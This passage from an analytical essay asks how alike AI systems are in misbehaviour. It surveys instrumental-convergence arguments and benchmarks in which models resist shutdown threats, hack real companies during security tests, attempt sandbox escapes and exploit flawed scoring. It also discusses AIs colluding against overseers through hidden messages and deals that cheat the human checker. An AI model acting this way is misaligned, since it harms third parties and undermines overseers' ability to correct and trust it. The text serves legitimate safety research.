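Hubinger expects separately trained systems to pick up similar unintended goals even if their weights differ, because training favours goals that are simple and quick to compute. A later post, written under his mentorship, draws on the statistics of machine learning for support.

Suppose someone trains the same kind of network many times on different samples of data. The average squared error of its predictions has three parts:

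error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the networks' average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how widely the individual networks' predictions scatter around that average, and noise is the part of the data that no network could predict. When variance is low, the networks make nearly the same predictions, right or wrong. Statisticians used to expect variance to grow with the size of a model, because a large model can fit the random quirks of its own sample. Studies of neural networks found that variance rises to a peak and then falls as networks grow, so beyond a certain size, larger networks make more similar predictions. The post adds that networks seem more likely to compute simple functions even before training, which could lead separate runs to similar solutions.

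This is evidence for similarity, but only in average predictions on ordinary cases. Two models can agree on 999 cases in 1,000 and differ on the one where a user orders them to shut down. The theory also assumes that every network learns by the same method from the same kind of data, but developers can vary both. Even under those assumptions, one analysis found that variance falls only when the number of examples and the number of features in the data are in the right ratio.

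*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models* (2025) describes four phases of training, in which models start out uniform, converge sharply, diverge sharply and then slowly converge again. Larger models reconverged faster and smaller ones did not reconverge at all, which fits the claim about size. But the models agreed more reliably on common words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more content. If conduct follows the same pattern, models will be less alike in unusual situations than in familiar ones, and the unusual situations would include most opportunities to seize power.

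Random variation matters more near the model size at which an ability first appears. Training runs near that size can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it, even if they differ only in their random starting point. If one model shows no ability to deceive, for example, another trained with the same recipe might still have it.

A single model can also make different errors from one attempt to the next. Anthropic researchers measured how much of a model's error across repeated attempts came from variance rather than bias, and called that share "incoherence". The longer models reasoned and the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. So even copies with the same weights may go wrong in different ways on a long task. That makes a shared plan harder to carry out, but a shared bias can still affect every copy.

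### Different goals, same means

Another argument for generalising applies whatever goals AI systems have. According to this argument, possible minds vary enormously, as Yudkowsky says, but even very different minds would want some of the same things as means to their goals.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, which he defines as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will resist being switched off because it could no longer play, and it will try to get more computing power because that would improve its play. Its goal includes no concern for anyone it might hurt in the process.

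Omohundro goes further, saying that such systems will converge on a particular architecture, the rational economic agent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A system able to modify itself would have reason to remove inconsistencies like this. Bostrom (2012) is more cautious in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit them, and that it may save effort by keeping them.

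Bostrom combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For self-preservation, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
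2. In many situations, the agent can do more for that goal later if it still exists.
3. The agent is good enough at reasoning about means and ends to recognise this.
4. It therefore has a reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on its own survival.

And for resources:

1. Matter, energy, space, time and computing power can serve almost any goal, given good enough technology.
2. The agent has that technology, or can get it.
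3. Acquiring more resources costs the agent less than they are worth to it.
4. It therefore has a reason to acquire more.

An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to acquire more resources. If its only goal is to make 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to check that it has made 32, then check again. It would have no reason to stop unless checking had a drawback or it had something better to do. But Bostrom notes that agents without advanced technology may often find extra resources not worth acquiring. He also thinks software that can copy itself may have less reason to preserve any one copy than to preserve its goal.

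### Gallow's challenge

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks this argument confuses what would be useful to have with what it would be rational to pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he writes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. This challenges Bostrom's premise about the downsides of acquiring resources. We also can't assume that everything a superintelligence might do has few downsides for it, since a downside is something an agent doesn't want, and the orthogonality thesis leaves open what a superintelligence doesn't want.

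Gallow tests the convergence thesis by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires. For each way the world could go, *W*, a number *D*(*W*) measures how much Sia likes it. Each number is drawn independently and is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below an average that is the same for every *W*. Sia chooses the act *A* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all *W* of *D*(*W*) × *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*), where *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) is the probability of *W* if Sia does *A*.

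Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer any act *A* to another act *B* as to prefer *B* to *A*. If *A* is "take over the data centre" and *B* is "carry on calculating pi", rationality alone makes neither preference more likely. But Gallow finds some biases when Sia has three or more options, and others when one choice leads to another.

If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, Sia leans toward acts that leave less to chance. For example, one act might have a certain outcome, while another could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. Averaging over four outcomes pulls the result toward the middle, so the uncertain act's expected utility varies only half as much from one random set of desires to another. When there are many options, the certain act is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. But seizing resources may well leave more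 to chance than staying put.

Sia also leans toward keeping its present desires. Suppose it can choose between prizes *a* and *b* with its present desires, but will certainly take *a* if it changes them. It compares the better of two outcomes with a single outcome, and if the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times out of three.

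The remaining bias is toward having more choices later. If ten prizes appear on ten successive days and Sia must take exactly one, it has a nine in ten chance of passing up the first, because the best prize is probably still to come. This bias resembles a desire for power, but Gallow shows that it can conflict with survival. If Sia must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that offers the same choice again if it survives, a Sia with random desires is more likely to pull the trigger, because more possible plans begin that way.

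Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. Even the part he accepts has critics. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that none of the leading defences establishes a thesis strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity by seeking power.

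The weak point in Gallow's test is that Sia's desires are random. The values of different outcomes are independent, so Sia is as likely to prefer ten proved theorems to eleven as the other way round. Developers instead train AI systems for goals such as resolving more support tickets or finding more bugs, and when more is better, extra computing power usually helps. Gallow himself says that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire, but he sets this aside to assess Bostrom's argument on its own terms. Any convergence may therefore be due more to the sort of goals that people choose to train than to rationality itself.

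Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, no goal about final outcomes gives an expected-utility maximiser a reason to prefer the narrower option. Usually, though, each option leaves open something that the other rules out, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because such an agent could bring about almost any outcome it liked and the details of its goal would matter less. On this account, the thesis is less useful for predicting whether a purchasing system will ask for another server than for predicting the behaviour of a system that could take over the whole data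 centre and everything connected to it.

### Two systems and a hundred servers

Even if AI systems do converge on wanting the same things, they won't necessarily be on the same side. Suppose one system searches for antibiotics, another searches for mathematical proofs, and they share 100 servers. Their final goals are unrelated, so those goals don't conflict. If the antibiotic system can use at most 40 servers and the proof system at most 50, both can have all they want. But if each could use all 100, any server one gains is lost to the other. They become rivals because they need the same resource, and they wouldn't compete if the proof system needed a library instead of servers.

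How fiercely they compete depends on what extra servers are worth. Compare an even split with a fight that gives each an equal chance of getting everything and damages nothing:

- If output grows with the square root of the number of servers, 50 servers yield about 7.1 units and 100 yield 10. A fight is worth 5 on average, so both prefer to share.
- If output is proportional to the number of servers, the two are equally good, and any damage from the fight makes sharing better, as in Goldstein's model of war.
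- If neither can produce anything with fewer than 80 servers, an even split is worthless to both. Unless they can take turns, both prefer to fight.

The convergence argument implies that both systems want more servers. That is true in all three cases, so the argument doesn't show which case they are in. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy its competitors, and may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

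If humans control another 100 servers, the two systems could also both gain by taking control of them. The same sub-goal can lead AI systems to compete for the resources they already have and give them a reason to cooperate in taking resources from humans. Which reason is stronger depends on the odds of success and on whether the systems can trust each other to divide the gains.

Bostrom recognised part of this problem. He wrote that when a superintelligence may have rivals of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

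*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a system could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, since losing any one of them would then matter less. But each copy would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

### What developers have in common

The goals that developers train into AI systems are more alike than goals drawn at random, partly because developers use similar data and methods. Much of their training data is the same public text, so models from different companies can pick up the same misconceptions and the same stories about how an AI behaves. Many developers then use similar training methods, such as rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers. If one company's coding model learns to pass tests by tampering with them, a rival's model trained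 with the same kind of reward could exploit the same flaw.

Competition adds pressure to imitate. A commenter on Hubinger's argument compared AI systems to fighter planes, which went from being almost all cloth-covered biplanes in the First World War to metal-skinned monoplanes in the Second. The Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero came from three countries at war, but had more in common with each other than with the planes of 1917. An air force that kept an inferior design would lose, so designers converged on whatever worked.

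Other commenters replied that the answer depends on what one compares, since fighter planes are alike but vehicles in general vary. Similarly, AI systems that compete for the same job may become alike while AI systems in general stay varied. Even under wartime pressure, the Manhattan Project developed two kinds of atomic bomb because nobody was sure which would work. One commenter also imagined a case where imitation would fail, in which developers could align one type of AI but not another. Humans and their trusted systems might then face a rogue AI of a type they could not safely copy.

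The comparison with planes also suggests that competition will make AI systems similar in the features customers can see. Air forces could see how fast an enemy plane flew and how tightly it turned. AI customers can see whether a system finishes the job, how much it costs and how often it stops to ask permission, so developers competing for them will all be tempted to build systems that continue without asking. Customers will also punish failures they can see, such as an assistant insulting them, which pushes developers toward the same kinds of good conduct. They can't easily punish a tendency that appears once in a million tasks, or only when a system has a chance to take control. Competition does little to make systems alike in these hidden respects, except as a side effect of rewarding the same visible successes.

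### What one fault reveals about other systems

Suppose the company's coding system edits a test so that its faulty program passes. What should the manager conclude about the other three?

The help-desk system runs the same model, so it probably has the same tendency, even if its job gives it fewer chances to show it. Models are easy to copy, so many systems can run the same one, and this justifies quite confident claims about all of those systems. The purchasing system's later release may have the same fault if it started from the same weights or the same training recipe, but the developer may also have trained the fault out.

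The scheduling system comes from another developer, so the manager can only judge its likely similarity from shared data, similar rewards and a common market. These suggest that it may have similar tendencies, which gives the manager good reason to check whether it also games its targets, but not to assume that it does. Researchers would need to measure how often models from different developers share such faults.

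Instrumental convergence gives reason to expect only similar sub-goals, and only among systems that plan ahead and have goals that more resources would help them achieve. If all four systems meet these conditions, the manager can expect extra servers to be useful to each of them, whatever its other goals. Whether each system would try to take the servers depends on the downsides of trying and the chance of success.

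## How much do today's models differ in how they misbehave?

Researchers can find out how far models from different developers share a fault by giving them all the same test. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models from five developers the same test for "agentic misalignment", in which an agent chooses a harmful action rather than fail, or risk failing, at its goal.

Each run simulates a working day in which the model has an office job, an inbox, some tools and two or three easy tasks. While doing the tasks, it comes across a threat to itself, such as a planned shutdown or a cut in its computing power, and an opportunity to misbehave, such as a way around a safety control. The instructions don't point out either one. Zhang and colleagues took their five kinds of threat from the instrumental convergence thesis: the model could lose its continued operation, its present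 goals, the quality of its reasoning, its tools or its resources. They set each kind of threat in seven industries, which made 35 scenarios. Every model went through each scenario 25 times, and another model, GPT-5 mini, judged the results.

On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro took harmful actions in 62.1% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 54.6%, Grok 4.20 in 36.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 33.1%. The four GPT models had moderately low rates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was close to zero. A claim about what "AI" does when threatened can't be true of both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

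Every scenario threatened something that almost any agent has reason to protect, according to Bostrom's argument. If Sonnet 4.6 had such a reason, something else nearly always outweighed it, perhaps because its developer had trained it to treat harming people as very bad.

Zhang and colleagues found that no two models had the same pattern of weaknesses, which an average rate of misbehavior doesn't show. For example, two models could both misbehave in about 34% of runs overall, one at that rate in every scenario and the other always in 12 of the 35 scenarios and never in the other 23. A company could use the second model quite safely in a job like those 23 scenarios, but it could not use the first safely in any job. The company with four AI systems would need to know how a model behaves as a purchasing agent, under the pressures of that job.

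Models that misbehave equally often can also do so because of different faults. Zhang and colleagues checked each model's written reasoning for four things: whether the model noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that taking it would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. Some models did harm without showing all four. A model that shows it understands the situation and does harm anyway has bad values, or acts as if it did. If a model's reasoning never recognises that the action is wrong, the model may just be less capable, or the reasoning may leave out what drove the choice.

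The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Each scenario pairs one threat with one opportunity, so a high rate under shutdown threats might be due to the opportunities paired with them. The judge could also be biased, since it is an OpenAI model, as are four of the ten models it judged. Bias could change the order of models with similar scores, but it is very unlikely to produce a gap of 62 percentage points.

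### Tests the models may recognise

Zhang and colleagues built on a small set of scenarios that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. In one, a model can blackmail an executive, and in another it can engage in corporate espionage. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran these two scenarios on four models, with two styles of prompt and three tries at each combination, for a total of 48 runs. None ended in a harmful action. Some of the blackmail runs hit a length limit before the model had finished, but its reasoning up to that point was leaning toward refusing.

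Models that all score zero on an old test may have learned the test rather than become alike in behaving well. *Narration-of-Thought* suggests that the scenarios have been public for so long that developers' training now leads models to refuse them. Each model also had only 12 runs, and a model that misbehaved a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of getting through 12 independent runs without misbehaving. Models still differed very widely on the newer scenarios in *AM-Bench*, which came out some months later.

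METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, raised a related worry when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. Such awareness also makes models harder to compare, because some of the difference between their rates of misbehaviour may come from how readily each one spots tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by leaving each model to discover the threat for itself and by making their scenarios less urgent than earlier ones. That should help, but a capable model may still notice that the scenario is unusual.

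### Do models want the same things?

What a model does in a scenario depends on a lot of details, so some researchers have tried to measure preferences directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked in both orders and repeated the questions, which gave them the probability that a model would pick one outcome over another. They then gave each outcome *x* a utility that varies around an average μ<sub>x</sub> with variance σ<sub>x</sub>², and chose the numbers that best fitted the answers:

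P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model picks each half the time. If the gap between the averages equals the square root in the formula, the model picks the better one about 84% of the time.

Each model therefore ends up with a list of 500 average utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared the lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are exactly proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The better two models did on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the more similar their lists were, and this held across model families. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence" and suspect that it comes from overlapping training text.

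This supports some claims about capable models as a class. More capable models were increasingly opposed to gaining power by coercion. Less reassuringly, they were also increasingly opposed to having their own values changed. A few capable models still rated coercive power quite favourably, and these exceptions will matter more than the trend to someone worried about takeover.

Two models can also have very similar utilities overall but disagree about an outcome that matters. Suppose they have identical utilities for 499 outcomes, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but one rates the remaining outcome at +2 and the other at −2. Their cosine similarity is still 0.984. If that outcome is "the AI copies itself to a server its developer can't reach", the two models pose very different risks.

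Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to conduct. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, even the largest models named the option they had rated highest only a little over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it might deny this preference if asked directly. The study dates from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether today's models have kept converging.

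### Competing alike, cooperating differently

Games come somewhat closer to conduct, because each choice affects the player's score. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from experimental economics. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting scores more in any single round whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect score less than two who always cooperate. The game lasted ten rounds, which both players knew, and the options had neutral labels such as "J" and "F".

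The models were much alike in games that reward competing well or coordinating on a common choice. Affonso measures spread by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which was 0.06 for success at coordinating and 0.11 for depth of strategic reasoning. The models differed much more in how often they cooperated. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% of the time. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

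A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did, but a developer's earlier models are still not a safe guide to its next one. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company whose purchasing agent had built good relations with suppliers could lose those relations by upgrading the model.

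The rates also depend on whom a model plays. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Those figures imply that, with no change in its disposition, Opus 4.6 would cooperate about 75% of the time against opponents who cooperate in 80% of rounds and about 22% of the time against opponents who cooperate in 20% of rounds.

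The models in Affonso's study did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly small ones, played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, and only once per combination. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated 39 to 40% of the time, and its larger models 69 to 71.5%. Affonso takes this gap as a sign that cooperation grows with capability, but some of it may come from the difference in opponents. The OpenAI and Google trends are more reliable, since all the small models in them were in the group of sixteen. The contrast between GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6 is also reliable, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even right after its opponent had cooperated.

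The averages don't show how the models behaved in the final round, when their opponents could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine, then never in round ten. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. A tester who stopped after nine rounds would have seen two fairly cooperative models. Many takeover arguments depend on what a system does once nobody can punish it, and the two models differed sharply on that, at least in this game.

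Defecting in a game isn't misaligned in itself, since a user may want a hard bargainer, and cooperation between AI systems can be collusion against the people they serve. So Affonso's results are better evidence about how much models' dispositions vary than about which models are good.

Training may explain why models' preferences converge while their cooperation diverges. Affonso suggests that models get their logic and strategic skill from training text that developers largely share, and their social habits from later training that each developer does differently. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' guess about training text, but neither study varied the training to test the explanation. If the explanation is right, claims about AI as a class will be more reliable for what models learn from shared text than for what each developer adds afterwards. A model's reluctance to do harm probably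 depends a good deal on that later training.

### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during "capture the flag" security tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The same kind of accident at three rival developers looks like evidence of a trait that frontier models share.

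But the same outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, while a configuration fault had left the internet open. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Irregular called Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that an Irregular spokesperson confirmed the same problems were behind Google's three incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the fault lies in the supply chain for evaluations rather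 than in individual models.

That is half right. Three reports that trace back to one faulty set-up are closer to one observation than to three. The fault explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't explain what they did when signs appeared that the systems were real, and there they differed:

- Gemini stopped as soon as it realised that it had entered real companies' systems, according to Sabin.
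- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated, and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.
- An unreleased Anthropic research model attacked real systems for some time, then concluded that they were real and stopped.

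In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon an impossible task, but another fault in the set-up prevented it from stopping, and it then broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic had also changed its view of the incidents and now saw two kinds of misalignment in them: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

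Much of the evidence for this came from replays, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its own record, sometimes after editing what it had seen. In unedited replays, Opus 4.7 went on engaging with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old left the rate at about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 had accepted that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission.

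Mythos 5, from the same developer and in the same faulty environment, did similar damage through a different error. When researchers showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly drawn that conclusion in its written reasoning for about 1%. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it mention the possibility more often but hardly changed what it did. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

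The models did share one weakness. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next move, but in only 40% if three turns of its own work came in between. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model. Testers could therefore measure a failure rate of 10% or 60% for the same model, depending on where they put the reminder.

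The research model's decision to stop gave Anthropic some hope in July that newer models were behaving better. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so its original decision was probably luck. Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but researchers would need to replay those incidents to tell how reliably it stops.

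### Eight Claude models in two tests

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. In the capture-the-flag test, models could reach the solution only by going outside the permitted systems. Researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In the sandbox test, models did ordinary coding work that they could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of their closed environment. Researchers counted concrete attempts to cross that boundary.

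| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag test | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A model's rank in one column doesn't predict its rank in the other. The rank correlation between the columns is exactly zero, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Anthropic's summary calls Mythos 5 the worst model across all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in the sandbox test.

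Sonnet 4.6 is also the model that hardly ever misbehaved in Zhang and colleagues' office scenarios. In those scenarios it had a reason to misbehave to protect itself, while in the sandbox tasks the reason was to finish a job. It may well push too hard in its user's interest while rarely acting in its own. A buyer would think it the safest of the ten models or avoid it, depending on whether they had seen only the office results or only the sandbox results.

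Anthropic warns against taking its percentages at face value. An automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In every capture-the-flag run with severe harm, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in its reasoning, and it was right. Anthropic also doubts that the tests rank its models precisely. That doubt makes the zero correlation less surprising and is a reason to distrust any single ranking.

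Another simulation suggests a possible reason why models differ. It copied parts of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight Claude models attacked the simulated platform. Researchers also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, and that version attacked the platform in 38% of runs. Anthropic suspects that learning to exploit flawed scoring is also the main reason its models differ in the sandbox test. If so, a developer can make its next model behave better by fixing the scoring of its training tasks.

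### How much of it was the set-up?

Irregular's mistake doesn't explain every case, because models have also crossed boundaries without it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test of its own, and that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, not through internet access left open by mistake, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

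There is evidence that at least some Anthropic and OpenAI models tend to go past limits to complete a task. For Meta and Google, these incidents show only that at least one model will attack a real company when a faulty test puts it within reach. That is enough to justify better containment for every developer's tests, but it doesn't show how often any developer's models do this.

Counting incidents doesn't show how common the trait is either. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, about four in every 100,000. But a model with no working connection could not have reached a real company whatever its disposition, so the rate should be calculated only from runs in which the internet was actually open and the target could not be reached by permitted means. Estimating how common the trait is would take many runs of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Muse Spark models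 in one contained copy of the faulty environment, with the same prompts and the same reminders in the same places. Anthropic's replications come closest to this, but they include only Claude.

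## Would different AI systems coordinate with one another?

Two models that break the same rules will not necessarily work together. Karnofsky's argument from numbers and Goldstein's argument about war both assume a group of AIs that can coordinate. The hope that other AIs will stop a rogue one depends on the loyal AIs coordinating and the conspirators failing to do so.

### Twenty superintelligences

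In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues against a safety plan in which AIs check one another's work. He imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligences with different goals, and expects the superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with humans. He thinks a group of agents can probably act like one agent once its members are intelligent enough, and that people could not prevent this by setting them against each other.

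In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. They could cheat their human overseers as follows:

1. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants.
2. The checker examines the designer and verifies that it will keep this commitment.
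3. The checker approves a design that frees them both from human control.
4. The designer hands over half the universe.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. People can break their promises, so they rely on courts and reputations to make promises believable. An AI that could read another's code might be able to prove what the other would do. Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences can't do this, and that humans can't join such deals because we can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. For readers who distrust this reasoning, he offers a simpler version, in which the designer hides code in its design for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs.

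Today's models are far from being able to verify each other's commitments by inspecting each other's code. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to read a commitment from them. The leading companies also keep their weights secret from each other, so a Claude agent can't inspect Gemini's. Even an AI that could inspect a rival's code would have to verify that the rival was actually running it.

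*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay in support of Yudkowsky's conclusion, describes a way to coordinate without reading any code:

1. For any situation and any set of goals there is a best action, and to reason well is to find it.
2. Poor reasoners go wrong in their own ways, but good reasoners become more and more alike.
3. A superintelligence can therefore predict the others by looking at its own reasoning.
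4. If it decides to join a conspiracy and share the gains honestly, it can infer that the others will decide the same.
5. The superintelligences conspire without exchanging a message.

The essay compares different AI systems to two suspects who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without arranging it. It compares humans to a third suspect, who knows the other two less well, tells a different story and gets caught, although they meant him no harm.

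The weak point is the inference that the other AIs will decide the same way. Two AIs could reason equally well and each conclude that it should betray the other. According to the essay, a way of thinking that led to betrayal would leave all of them worse off, so each would drop it and expect the others to do the same. But this assumes that an AI should treat its own change of mind as a reason to act as if the others had changed theirs, and philosophers disagree about that. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should consider what its choice indicates about other agents' choices. Under *causal decision theory*, it should consider only what its choice causes, and a decision in one data centre doesn't cause a decision in another.

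The first step also makes the best action depend on an agent's goals, so AIs with different goals could use the same reasoning and choose differently, unless their situations were closely parallel.

### Allies of convenience

The same essay treats both mechanisms as plausible but not necessary for coordination, because rivals often unite against someone weaker. For example, oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit the same population. The essay attributes this to powerful parties communicating faster and more often with each other than with the weak.

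It tells the story of a tribe that two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. That nation seriously considers the offer, but it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. In those meetings it drops hints about the offer to gain small advantages, and the rival works out what is going on and makes a better offer. Although neither nation is loyal to the other, they can bargain while the tribe is absent, and they end up cheating it together.

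AIs could talk to each other much faster than to us, perhaps in messages hidden in ordinary text that only another very capable AI would notice. They would need a way to divide what they took. The essay suggests that they could build a successor whose values were a weighted sum of theirs and give all their resources to it. It also notes that each AI might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour.

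AIs with different goals could still have reason to attempt a takeover together. Suppose each of two AIs values its own control of the world at 1 and every other outcome at 0. A joint takeover has a 50% chance of success, and if it succeeds, each AI is equally likely to end up in control. Each AI expects 0.25 from the attempt and 0 from continued human control, so both join. If each disliked the other's victory as much as it liked its own, the attempt would have an expected value of 0 and neither would have a reason to join. An AI that valued continued human control at 0.6 would refuse. Humans stay in control if the attempt fails, so the attempt would be worth 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55 to that AI, which is less than 0.6.

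That last case matters because AIs may be partly aligned. A commenter on the essay expected partly aligned AIs to form a coalition around their shared concern for humans, and misaligned ones to form a rival coalition out of necessity, much as the Allies and the Axis did in the Second World War. The commenter also objected that colonial powers mostly fought one another, with tribes on both sides, and that the tribes' choice of allies affected how they fared. The author conceded that this was a stronger argument than the one the essay had attacked, but asked how often the colonised ended up better off. Colonial history is poor evidence both that AIs would unite and that humans would be safe if they didn't.

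### Law, trade and small steps

Matthew Barnett, who denies that AIs would form a natural coalition, still expects some of them to become much better at coordinating with each other than people are. He thinks this ability will grow gradually, vary from one AI to another, and not follow automatically from greater intelligence. He expects humans to hand control of the world to AIs when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans. Perfect coordination among AIs would then become a problem only after humans are no longer in charge.

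In the meantime, Barnett expects AIs with different values to rely on law, compromise and trade. Even a very powerful agent usually loses less by working within a legal system than by going to war. He also thinks a group can coordinate unusually well without making the legal system collapse. Merchants in a close-knit community, for example, may trust each other far more than they trust outsiders and still have good reason to want working courts.

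One objection is that AIs' ability to coordinate can grow gradually and still end with all of them acting as one. Barnett replies that people would see the concentration of power coming, notice the harm before it became extreme, and pull back. That depends on whether they recognise the trend as dangerous. They may see growing coordination as an improvement in the product, because customers want AI agents that work well together.

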